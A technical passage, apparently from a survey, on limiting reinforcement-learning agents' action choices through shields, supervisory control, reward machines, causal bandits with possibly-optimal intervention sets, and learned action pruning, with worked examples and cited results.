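In the first pass, step 2 removes nothing and step 3 removes I. In the second pass, step 2 removes F, because the agent can't prevent a wrong code, and step 3 then removes C, whose only action leads to F. The third pass changes nothing. State A remains but loses the action *promise*. The agent may still promise a refund in state D, after verification. The agent must therefore verify before promising, a rule that the algorithm derived and nobody wrote down.

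If the agent may hand a failed case to a human, state I has a way to finish, so the algorithm removes nothing and an early promise stays available. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar calculation for AI agents' tool calls, and its acceptable endings include stopping without acting and escalating to a human. A missing escalation edge does more damage when the builder uses lookahead, because the algorithm also removes earlier actions for which escalation was the only way to finish.

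A restriction is *nonblocking* if every state the agent can reach has a permitted path to an ending. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* proves that its algorithm produces the *maximally permissive* safe and nonblocking restriction, which means that any other such restriction also blocks every action this one blocks. If the algorithm removes the starting state, no such restriction exists, and the builder has to change the rules or add an ending.

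### Programs with some choices left open

Builders can go beyond blocking actions and write most of the agent's behaviour themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) do this with *hierarchies of abstract machines*, programs that leave some decisions to learning. Each state in a machine takes an action, calls another machine as a subroutine, returns control to the caller, or offers a choice. In their robot example, a machine drives the robot along a hallway until it meets an obstacle, and the learner then chooses between backing away and following the wall.

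The agent only has to learn which action to take where it has a choice, because the program determines everything in between. For example, the correct path in the refund graph from the first section has five steps, but the first and last allow only one action each, which leaves three choices.

Parr and Russell adapted *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Their version updates the estimate each time the agent reaches a new choice:

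$$Q([s_c, m_c], a) \leftarrow Q([s_c, m_c], a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \beta_c V([t, n]) - Q([s_c, m_c], a)\big]$$

Here $s_c$ and $m_c$ are the environment state and machine state at the previous choice, and $a$ is the agent's choice there. $r_c$ is the reward collected since then, and $\beta_c$ is the accumulated discount, which makes later rewards count for less. $V([t,n])$ is the estimated value of the new choice point, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update.

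In a maze of about 3,600 states, this method needed 270,000 learning steps to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9 million. Parr and Russell proved that it converges to the best policy consistent with the machine, but that policy may be much worse than the best one overall. If the machine allows only "right" and "down", the agent never finds a route that includes a step up.

### Blocking only what could lead to a violation

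A shield leaves more decisions to the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety automaton and a rough model of the environment. They treat the product of the two as a game in which the environment can choose any outcome the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation whatever happens next.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The product has 602 states. Although the rules don't contain a 93-litre limit, the resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve above that level, since three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres.

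If the real environment behaves as the model allows, the shield prevents every violation during and after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to an unavoidable violation. Algorithms that converge on ordinary tasks still converge with a shield, provided the learner also observes the shield's state. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Blocking unsafe actions does not always speed up learning, however. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations but did not change the score.

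These guarantees depend on the model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The designer assumed that the two would never happen at once. If they do, no action satisfies the rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Other shields allow a small risk of violation, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the designer set the risk threshold.

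A shield for safety rules always leaves the agent at least one action, but it does not ensure that the agent can finish the task. *Supervisory control theory*, an older branch of engineering, covers both requirements. The theory describes a system by the sequences of events the system can produce, and adds a *supervisor* that may disable some events. In the classical theory, as Reniers and Cai (2024) explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, the supervisor only enables or disables events and does not choose among them. Their extension lets the supervisor force certain events before an uncontrolled one can happen. A refund agent could use this to send a confirmation before the customer leaves the chat.

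Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, combined supervisory control with Q-learning. Before training, the builder can test whether any supervisor could enforce the rules:

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L(M) \subseteq \overline{K}$$

In this formula, $\overline{K}$ is the set of all beginnings of permitted sequences, $\Sigma_u$ is the set of events that the supervisor can't disable, and $L(M)$ is the set of sequences that can occur. The condition holds when, after any permitted beginning, no event in $\Sigma_u$ that could come next leads to a forbidden sequence.

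In their factory example, one robot carries items to a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot empties the buffer. Each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full, it can meet its deadline only if the second robot empties the buffer in time. If the second robot then breaks down, the first misses its deadline. The rules therefore fail the test, and the closest enforceable version lets the first robot pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

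During training, the algorithm excludes actions that lead to a violation state. It learns a separate set of Q-values for every combination of automaton states, so two rule automata with five states each require 25 sets. In a simulated delivery task, the agent had to collect three items in order, make no U-turns, and follow a fixed recovery sequence after accidentally dropping an item. After 500,000 episodes, Raman and colleagues switched off random exploration, and the agent completed the task optimally every time. The researchers did not compare it with an agent that could take any action, so the experiment shows that the method works but does not measure how much time it saves.

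### Rewarding progress without forbidding anything

An automaton can also guide the agent through rewards alone, leaving it free to take any action at any time. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite-state machine that tracks the agent's progress and determines the reward at each stage. In one example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine moves to its second state when the agent gets the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. If the agent steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward.

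Because the learner has access to the machine, it can reuse each experience. Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that the office is not a good place to get coffee. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues also computes the reward for the same movement in every other machine state, so the agent learns a route to the office that it can use once it has coffee. In a task where a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points, a standard algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps. With these extra experiences, the robot completed an average of nine laps per episode.

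Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to reward partial progress. They assign a number $\Phi(u)$, called a potential, to each machine state $u$ and change the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$ to

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the potentials are −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 once it has some, and 0 at the end. An ordinary step then earns 0.09 without coffee and 0.1 with it. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the starting potential, so every policy's discounted total rises by exactly 0.9 and the best policy stays the best.

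This guarantee applies to the policy that the agent finally learns and does not prevent harm during training. All endings must have the same potential, so stepping on a decoration now earns an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1.0. Delivering the coffee still earns more in total, but the agent has to learn this by trial and may break many decorations first. A reward machine therefore suits tasks in which mistakes during training do little harm.

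Splitting the task at the machine's states can also lead to a worse policy. In another version, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a separate subpolicy for each transition. This version often learned faster at first, but its coffee subpolicy always went to the nearest coffee machine, even when a more distant one would have made the whole trip shorter.

### When the best policy stays reachable

A restriction preserves the best achievable return if at least one optimal policy for the unrestricted problem never takes a blocked action. The refund graph without the escalate edge fails this condition, because every optimal policy escalates in 2% of cases. The condition is hard to check directly, because a builder who already knew an optimal policy would not need to train an agent.

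*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives a test for whether an agent restricted by rules can still explore enough to learn the optimal values. The test doesn't require knowing the rewards. Q-learning finds the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state. A rule can block an action after one history and still allow it in the same environment state after another. Chen proves that the agent can still try every action in every non-goal state if and only if, for each such state $s$ and every action $a$, some permitted sequence leads to $s$ and remains permitted when the agent adds $a$. To check this, the builder collects the product states that contain each non-goal $s$ and confirms that every action is allowed in at least one of them.

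Chen applies the test to a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right. The first rule forbids two moves to the right in a row. An agent that has just moved right into the second cell of the top row can't move right again. But if it reaches that cell by going down, right and up, it can then move right. The same holds for the other cells, so the rule passes.

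The second rule allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there, and the rule fails Chen's condition. If every move has the same reward, the failure does no harm in this grid, because the agent can alternate between down and right and still arrive in six moves, the minimum. But if the goal were at the top right, an unrestricted agent would need three moves and the restricted one nine, since each move to the right would require a move down before it and a move up later. Chen's condition is necessary for learning the value of every action, but it is stricter than necessary for keeping one best route.

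The test also requires a known environment in which each action has only one possible result. It preserves the values of the unrestricted task, so an agent that later acts on them without the supervisor may move right twice in a row. These values are correct only if the learning update considers all actions in the next state, not just the permitted ones.

Many safety rules are bound to fail Chen's test. If the environment state includes whether the customer is verified, "no refund before verification" means, by design, that the agent never tries a refund in an unverified state. For such rules, the builder has to return to the simpler condition and decide whether the blocked action would ever have been the best one and, if so, whether the shop is willing to give it up.

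A restriction can avoid this trade-off if it removes only sequences that can't happen or can't affect the reward. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2024), in *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, write facts about cause and effect in temporal logic and combine the resulting automaton with a reward machine. In their example, an agent may bring either coffee or soda to an office. The soda lies behind a one-way door, and a flower pot that the agent must not touch blocks the only way on to the office. The formula is

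$$\mathbf{G}(\text{soda} \to (\neg\text{office}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{flower pot}))$$

The algorithm computes the highest and lowest future reward possible from each combined state. Once the agent has taken the soda, both are zero, so the algorithm ends the episode and the agent wastes no time exploring that room. The algorithm found the optimal policy in significantly fewer steps than the same learner without the formula. It kept this advantage when Corazza and colleagues added a redundant automaton that made the state space five times larger.

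The method provably converges to an optimal policy if the causal facts are correct. If the room had a second exit that the formula left out, the algorithm would still end every episode at the soda, so the agent would never find that exit.

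## Using a known causal graph to rule out interventions

The formula in the coffee and soda example cuts off a path that can't lead to any reward. A causal graph can sometimes rule out more, including choices that affect the reward but can never be the best. This requires only the graph, so the agent can drop those choices before trying anything.

### Observing and intervening

A *structural causal model* describes how an environment produces the values of its variables. It consists of observed variables, hidden variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes the variable's value from its direct causes. The causal graph shows which variables enter each function, but not the functions themselves. A hidden variable that enters two functions is a *hidden common cause*, or unobserved confounder.

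Suppose an agent manages an invented repair shop. Each device arrives with fault 0 or fault 1, equally often. The technician can see the fault, $U$, but the agent can't. The technician looks the fault up in a chart, $Z$, and fits part 0 or part 1, which is $X$. Part 1 repairs fault 0 and part 0 repairs fault 1. Chart 1 is correct and chart 0 has the labels swapped, but the agent doesn't know this. The repair succeeds if $Y = 1$. The model has two functions, taken from an example by Bareinboim and colleagues:

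$$X = Z \oplus U, \qquad Y = X \oplus U$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when the two values differ and 0 when they are equal. In the graph, arrows run from $Z$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $Y$, and the hidden fault $U$ affects both $X$ and $Y$.

An intervention on $X$, written $do(X=1)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant 1 and leaves all the other functions unchanged. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into $X$, including the one from $U$, whereas observing that $X = 1$ leaves every arrow in place.

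Suppose technicians in the shop use the correct chart 90% of the time when nobody interferes. Then 90% of the devices they fit with part 1 work. But if the agent orders part 1 for every device, only half work, because the choice of part no longer depends on the fault.

### Nine interventions, of which four are worth trying

In a *bandit problem*, the agent repeatedly makes a one-step choice and learns from each reward. In a *causal bandit*, the agent chooses which variables to set and to what values. In the repair shop, it can set the chart, the part, both or neither, which gives nine interventions. The table assumes that technicians are equally likely to pick either chart when the agent doesn't set it.

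| Intervention | Number of versions | Share of devices repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Set nothing | 1 | 50% |
| Set chart 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Set chart 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Set the part | 2 | 50% |
| Set the chart and the part | 4 | 50% |

An agent that always sets every variable can choose only among the four versions in the last row. However long it trains, it never repairs more than half of the devices, because its orders override the one person who can see the fault.

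An agent that knows the graph but not the table can still discard five of the nine interventions. Once it has set the part, the chart has no effect, so the four double interventions only duplicate the two versions of setting the part. Setting nothing can't be the best choice either. The chart has no hidden common cause with the repair, so the result of setting nothing is an average of the results of the two charts:

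$$\mu_{\varnothing} = \sum_z P(z)\,\mu_{z} \;\le\; \max_z \mu_{z}$$

Here $\mu_z$ is the expected reward from setting the chart to $z$, and $\mu_\varnothing$ is the expected reward from setting nothing. An average can't exceed its largest term.

The graph can't shorten the list any further, because whether it is better to set the chart or the part depends on the functions. Bareinboim and colleagues keep the same graph but change the last function to $Y = X + U$. Setting $X$ to 1 then gives an average reward of 1.5, while setting $Z$ to either value gives 1. The agent has to find out by trial which intervention is better.

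### How the graph identifies the candidates

Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), turned these arguments into a general test. They call a set of variables a *minimal intervention set* if no proper subset gives the same expected reward in every model with this graph. A set is minimal if each of its variables has a directed path to the reward that avoids the rest of the set. The set $\{X, Z\}$ is not minimal because the only path from $Z$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.

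A minimal set is *possibly optimal* if, in at least one model with this graph, its best setting beats the best setting of every other minimal set. To test a set $W$ in which the agent can set every variable except the reward:

1. Delete all arrows into $W$, including those from hidden common causes. Then drop every variable that no longer influences the reward.
2. Start a "territory" that contains only the reward. Add every variable that shares a hidden common cause with a member of the territory, and everything that those variables influence. Repeat until nothing changes.
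3. Collect the variables outside the territory that have an arrow into it. These are the *border*.
4. The set $W$ is possibly optimal if and only if it equals the border.

| Set $W$ | Territory | Border | Possibly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $X, Y$ | $Z$ | no |
| $Z$ | $X, Y$ | $Z$ | yes |
| $X$ | $Y$ | $X$ | yes |
| $X$ and $Z$ | $Y$ | $X$ | no |

No hidden common cause links the territory to anything outside it, so leaving a border variable free only averages over its possible values, as with the chart. Setting it to its best value is at least as good. Variables inside the territory may respond usefully to hidden causes, as the technician does. Lee and Bareinboim prove that every border is possibly optimal by constructing a model in which setting the border correctly nearly always earns the reward, and any intervention inside the territory cuts the success rate to half or less.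 The list is therefore complete, and shortening it would require information beyond the graph.

If no hidden common cause links the reward to any variable that influences it, the reward's direct causes are the only set of variables that could be optimal to control. If there is such a link, controlling the direct causes could still be optimal, but controlling a different set may be better, so the common assumption that it is best to control the direct causes can be wrong.

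### What the shorter list gains

Lee and Bareinboim simulated a larger problem in which agents could set five binary variables. The agents used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each intervention with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far.

| Interventions the agent tries | Number | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Chance of choosing the best one at the end |
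|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 16 | 91 | 99% |
| All minimal sets | 75 | 472 | 97% |
| All sets | 243 | 1,469 | 85% |
| Every variable at once | 32 | 2,785 | 0% |

The agent that tried every intervention had 16 times the regret of the agent with the shortest list, and about 16 times as many inferior interventions to eliminate. The agent that set every variable at once had fewer options than the first agent, but they did not include the best one.

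Bareinboim and colleagues report a similar simulation in which the graph is less helpful. The agent can set three of the five variables that influence the reward, and six of the eight sets are possibly optimal. After 10,000 rounds, the average regret was 656 for an agent that tried all sets, 467 for one that tried only minimal sets and 359 for one that tried only possibly optimal sets. It fell to 281 when the agent also shared data between interventions. Data can be shared when, for example, the effect of one variable on the next is the same whether or not the agent sets a third, so each trial also provides information about interventions the agent did not choose.

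In another of their simulations, the agent can read a signal before it acts. A conventional agent reads the signal and then sets both available variables, which earns at most 0.75 per round. Setting only the first variable to match the signal earns 1, because the second then responds to a hidden cause. The conventional agent's average regret was 3,198, compared with 1,135 for an agent that tried every combination of signals and variables, and 50 for one that tried only the combinations that could be optimal. Bareinboim and colleagues say that finding a complete graph-based test for problems with such signals remains an open problem.

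When a problem has several rewards, such as benefit and safety, comparing interventions in pairs is not enough, as Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026) show in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*. In one example, setting a variable to 0 gives expected rewards of 0 and 1, setting it to 1 gives 0.5 and 0, and leaving it alone gives 0.25 and 0.25. Neither setting is better than leaving it alone on both rewards. But choosing between the two settings by coin toss gives 0.25 and 0.5, so leaving the variable alone is never worthwhile. Elahi and colleagues also prove that a graph test published in 2025 for several rewards keeps some intervention sets that can never be optimal, which wastes trials.

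### Knowledge from another environment

Suppose the repair shop opens a branch in a second city, and the agent already has data from the first. Both cities have the same graph and therefore the same four candidates, but the candidates' ranking may differ. If 40% of devices in the first city have fault 1, ordering part 1 for every device repairs 60% of them. If 70% of devices in the second city have fault 1, the same order repairs only 30%, and part 0 becomes the better choice.

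Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, describe a similar reversal for a blood pressure drug in Houston and Boston, whose populations differ in unobserved factors such as diet and exercise. *Transportability* is the question of which causal effects can be computed for a new environment from data collected elsewhere. Park and Lee add a marker to the graph pointing to each variable whose function or hidden causes may differ between the environments. The agent can reuse what it has learned about unmarked variables. In the shop, the mix of faults differs, so the markers point to the part and the repair.

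Even when old data don't determine a choice's expected reward, they may still narrow its possible range, and an agent can skip any choice whose upper limit is below what another choice achieves. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this for a two-stage medical treatment, using records of earlier decisions from the same environment. In one version, the agent could infer from the records that an inferior policy would earn at most 0.63, while the best policy earned 0.68. This agent learned much faster than one without the records. In another version, the limit was 0.99, too high to rule out any policy, and the two agents did equally well. Park and Lee's algorithm extends this idea to data from several environments, and their bound on its regret depends on how informative those data are.

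The list also depends on what the agent can control. In the drug example, if doctors can't set blood pressure directly, the possibly optimal sets are the blood pressure drug alone and that drug together with a diabetes drug.

### Whether to learn the graph first

When the causal graph is unknown, an agent could first run experiments to learn it and then use it to choose interventions. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, prove that this can be suboptimal. They assume no hidden variables, so if the agent can set enough variables at once, setting the reward's direct causes is optimal, but the agent doesn't know which variables these are.

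Their proof uses a class of problems that work like a panel of switches. The agent can set two switches per round, and the others stay off unless it turns on both master switches, which turn on all the rest. The reward is 1 if two particular switches are on, and the agent doesn't know which two. Turning on the masters always earns the reward, but because every switch is then on, the agent learns nothing about which two matter. To find out, it has to try other pairs, most of which earn nothing.

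If an agent tries all pairs equally often, its probability of misidentifying the direct causes shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that any agent whose error shrinks that fast accumulates regret in proportion to the number of rounds. They note that the construction is extreme. If every switch sometimes changed by chance, the agent would see some informative combinations while earning the reward, and the conflict would probably be weaker.

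They also show which part of the graph is valuable. Suppose there are $n$ variables with $\ell$ possible values each, the reward has $k$ direct causes, and the agent can set up to $m \ge k$ variables per round. In the worst case, the regret after $T$ rounds is then at least of order

$$\sqrt{T \max\!\left((\ell-1)^k \binom{n}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k},\; \ell^k\right)}$$

This holds even if the agent knows $k$ and every arrow among the non-reward variables. With ten binary variables, two direct causes and two settings per round, the bound is of order $\sqrt{45\,T}$. An agent that knew the two direct causes would have four combinations to compare, and its regret would be of order $\sqrt{4\,T}$. A builder who can ask an expert only a few questions should therefore ask which variables directly affect the reward.

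If the graph is unknown, the agent can also focus on finding good actions without identifying the direct causes. The algorithms of Shahverdikondori and colleagues do this, and in their experiments reduced regret by up to a factor of 20 compared with existing methods.

### From single choices to sequences

Each round in all these problems is independent of the last, but the steps in a workflow change what comes later. *Chronological Causal Bandits* (Dhir, 2021) takes a small step toward modelling this by repeating the repair-shop graph over time, with arrows from each copy to the next. The list of possibly optimal sets stays the same because the graph does, but the best choice on it may change. In Dhir's toy problem, setting $Z$ was best in the first trial, and once the agent had done that, setting $X$ was best in the second. An agent that ignored the first trial kept pursuing the old target.

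Longer tasks need facts about order, such as "after this event, that one can no longer happen". *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a type of graph for such facts, the *temporal-logic causal diagram*. Each node is a formula about events, and an arrow from $\varphi$ to $\psi$ means that whenever $\varphi$ holds at a point in the sequence, $\psi$ also holds at that point, written $\mathbf{G}(\varphi \to \psi)$. The arrows describe what the environment makes possible, whatever the agent does. Unlike Lee and Bareinboim's graphs, these diagrams don't represent hidden common causes.

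The coffee and soda formula from the previous section is one arrow in such a diagram. Corazza and colleagues give every event that the diagram rules out a penalty larger than any possible gain, so that the agent ignores it when planning. This can reverse the agent's preferences. In their example, soda delivered to the office always earns 1. Coffee earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, when the machine makes bad coffee, for an average of 0.91. Soda is the better choice under the reward rules alone, but it is worth nothing once the diagram rules out its delivery.

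In another of their tasks, the agent must open four doors and can choose the order, but door D leads into a trap with no way back to the others. Only the 6 of 24 possible orders that end with D can succeed. The agent learned faster and earned much higher rewards with the diagram than without it.

### When the graph is wrong

Suppose the person who drew the graph of the repair shop didn't realise that technicians look at the fault. The graph then has only the arrows from chart to part and from part to repair. Because the graph shows no hidden common cause, the test leaves only one possibly optimal set, the part. The agent tries part 0 and part 1, finds that each repairs half of the devices, and never tries chart 1, which would repair them all. Over 10,000 devices, it misses about 5,000 repairs.

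The agent can't discover the mistake from its own experience. Because the agent sets the part in every round, the chart has no effect on the repair, as the wrong graph predicts. Records from before the agent took over would reveal the mistake. The wrong graph predicts that the chart makes no difference among devices fitted with the same part, but in the records every device repaired with chart 1 works and every device repaired with chart 0 fails. A builder should therefore test the graph on such records, or have the agent not intervene in some rounds. These checks can still miss errors. If the records contained only the part and the result, any pattern in them would be compatible with both graphs.

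*Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) shows that an agent learning the graph doesn't have to find every hidden common cause, because only some of them change the list of possibly optimal sets. If it misses one that does, it can wrongly rule out the best intervention, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Adding a hidden cause that doesn't exist does much less harm than leaving out a real one. A model without a certain hidden cause is a special case of a model that allows for one, so the addition never removes the best intervention and only lengthens the list of candidates. The most cautious option is to use all minimal sets, because the test for minimality depends only on the arrows between observed variables. In the repair shop, this adds one candidate, setting nothing, to the other four. When Lee and Bareinboim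 simulated a problem with the same graph, regret after 1,000 rounds was 16 with the possibly optimal sets, 21 with the minimal sets, 43 with all nine interventions and 272 for an agent that set everything at once. The extra candidate is worth including unless the builder is sure about the hidden causes.

Allowing for hidden causes doesn't protect against a missing arrow. If the graph lacks the arrow from chart to part, the chart seems to have no influence on the repair, and both tests discard it. Temporal-logic causal diagrams carry a similar risk, as the overlooked second exit from the soda room shows. Corazza and colleagues did not test their method with false facts.

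### Use outside simulations

Gazi and colleagues wrote in a January 2026 survey that they knew of no real-world deployment of online reinforcement learning that explicitly used a causal graph to learn more efficiently. They explain that a graph leaves the agent with less to learn, so chance has less influence on its early decisions, but that a wrong graph biases those decisions. This tradeoff is most attractive when data are scarce, as in health apps that have only a few interactions with each user.

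One of their examples is HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. While preparing for its fifth deployment, researchers drew a causal graph that links each walking suggestion to the user's engagement with the app and daily commitment to being active. Gazi and colleagues want the assumptions in such a graph stated and justified before anyone relies on it, along with a sensitivity analysis to show how much the results depend on them. In the repair shop, that analysis could be as simple as redrawing the graph with a hidden common cause of the part and the repair, which would put the chart back on the list.

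## Learning which actions have effects and which subgoals come first

An agent without a causal graph can learn part of the causal structure from experience. It can estimate which actions have an effect in the current state and ignore the rest. It can also learn which intermediate results, or *subgoals*, it needs before others, and practise them in that order. Both approaches rely on estimates instead of an expert's knowledge, so the agent may mistakenly exclude a necessary action or subgoal.

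### Measuring the effect of an action

Many actions do nothing in most states. In MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, the agent has seven actions, and "pick up" changes nothing unless an object lies in front of the agent. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, detect such actions by comparing two distributions over the next state $s'$. One is the distribution after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The other is the average distribution when the agent follows its policy $\pi$. They define the causal effect of $a$ as the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

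$$C^\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\ln\frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P^\pi(s' \mid s)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*. An action scores zero if it has the same results as the policy's average behaviour.

These distributions are hard to compute when a state is, for example, an image. Bayes' rule gives the same ratio in an easier form:

$$\frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P^\pi(s' \mid s)} = \frac{P^\pi(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

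The numerator on the right is the probability that the agent took action $a$, given the states before and after. An *inverse dynamics model* is a network that estimates this probability. It only has to choose among the available actions, which is easier than predicting a whole image. If the two states reveal which action the agent took, that action had a distinctive effect. The agent trains this model on its own experience before the main training, along with a second network that outputs the scores directly.

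### An action that rarely works

Suppose the agent stands in front of a locked door and chooses among ten actions with equal probability. Nine of them change nothing. The tenth opens the door, but only 1% of the time. The door then opens with probability 0.01 after the tenth action and 0.001 under the average policy, so the tenth action scores

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014 \text{ nats.}$$

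An action that always produced a result no other action could produce would score $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$ nats. A threshold of 0.1 nats therefore discards the only action that can open the door. An agent choosing at random among all ten actions would open the door after 1,000 tries on average, but an agent with this threshold never would.

A lower threshold could work because the nine idle actions score only 0.001 each, but the estimates would have to be precise enough to tell 0.014 from 0.001. They depend on the door opening, which happens once in 1,000 random tries, so after 1,000 tries there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never seen it open. In that case, the tenth action gets the same score as the idle ones, and no threshold can separate them.

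The score also depends on the policy. An action with a certain and unique result scores $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is 2.3 if the policy chooses it 10% of the time but only 0.05 if the policy chooses it 95% of the time. An action the policy chooses often can therefore score low even though it has an effect. If the agent kept updating the scores during training, a threshold of 0.1 would remove a good action once its probability rose above about 90%. Liu, Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by training the estimator beforehand, starting from a random policy. On complex tasks, however, they add a curiosity reward during this earlier training, so the policy may already favour some actions.

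A third difficulty is that the formula compares an action with the average over all actions rather than with doing nothing. When a MiniGrid agent stands on open floor, three actions move or turn it and the other four are idle. If all seven are equally likely, each of the three scores $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ and each idle action scores $\ln(7/4) \approx 0.56$. If only one of the seven were idle, it would also score 1.95 because its result would be as rare as any other, so no single threshold in nats can identify the idle actions in every state.

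### Grouping similar actions

Liu, Jin and colleagues' full method first groups actions with similar results, using a KL divergence of 0.5 between their next-state distributions as the limit. It then calculates each action's share of the total effect in its group and applies a threshold to that share rather than to the raw score. It keeps the actions above the threshold and gives the others probability zero. An action that is alone in its group has a share of 1, so the method always keeps it. Of the four thresholds they tried, 0.8 worked best.

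With perfect estimates, this would keep the door-opener. The idle actions never open the door, so the divergence between the door-opener and an idle action is infinite, and the door-opener gets its own group. But a neural network rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero. If it estimates that an idle action opens the door once in a million tries, the divergence falls to about 0.08, and the door-opener is grouped with the idle actions. Its share of that group's effect is about 0.61, by far the largest but still below 0.8. A builder can avoid losing the door-opener by always keeping the strongest action in each group.

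Grouping actions by their effects also requires a state that records those effects. In the four-page shop described earlier, neither *verify* nor *refund* changes the page. If the agent observes only the page, both actions have the same result, so the method groups them together and keeps at most one. Adding the workflow state separates them, because the agent can then observe that verification has happened.

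### Results in mazes and games

Liu, Jin and colleagues first tested the method in a maze where the agent moves by switching actuators on and off. Six actuators give 64 possible actions and seven give 128, and many of these actions push the agent in similar directions. The full method did better than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and No Prior Mask (NPM), an earlier method that groups similar actions and keeps one from each group.

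The MiniGrid results help separate the contribution of grouping from that of the effect score. An agent earns 0 for failing a task and between 0.1 and 1 for completing it, with more for finishing quickly. The table shows average scores after training.

| Task | PPO | Effect score, no groups | Groups, random member | Groups and effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
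| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Four rooms, find the green ball | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four rooms, find the grey key | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four rooms, find the red ball | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Nine rooms, find the blue key | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On two other tasks, all four agents scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Picking a random action from each group matched the full method on seven of the eight tasks, so grouping accounts for nearly all the improvement in final scores. The effect score alone failed in the four-room mazes, as PPO did.

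The full method also explored faster. In the locked-door task, its agent had entered the second room by 100,000 steps, while the PPO and NPM agents were still exploring the first room at 200,000. That comparison did not include the version that picks a random member of each group, so the effect score may not be the reason for the faster exploration. On four Atari games with all 18 joystick actions enabled, the full method scored 6–8% higher than NPM and 6–39% higher than PPO.

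These experiments provide little evidence about actions like the door-opener. In MiniGrid, picking up a key or opening a door has no effect in most states, but it has a clear effect whenever its preconditions hold.

### Discovering prerequisites by practice

Removing idle actions leaves the agent with fewer choices but no plan. In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, the agent must gather materials and craft a series of tools before it can mine a diamond, and it earns no reward until it has one. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent discover which items it needs for which others. The environment is described by variables, such as the number of stone pickaxes the agent owns, and each subgoal is to increase or decrease one variable. The agent then repeats a cycle:

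1. It changes the variables it can already control and records how all the variables change from one step to the next. At the start, the only thing it controls is its own action.
2. A causal discovery algorithm searches these records for links from controlled variables to new ones.
3. The agent trains a policy for each new subgoal. This policy can take any basic action, such as a single move, or call the policies it has already learned for the variable's direct causes.
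4. If the new policy succeeds often enough, the agent adds the variable to those it controls.

The cycle ends when the algorithm finds no new links. A controller then learns which subgoals to pursue for the actual reward.

In the repair shop, the agent could order a part. In Minecraft, it can't set its number of pickaxes to one, so it has to learn to make a pickaxe before it can test what a pickaxe does. It then finds that owning one affects its chance of obtaining iron ore. Next, it learns to collect iron ore and can test what that leads to. Peng and colleagues found that records collected with these learned policies produced a more accurate causal graph than records of random actions.

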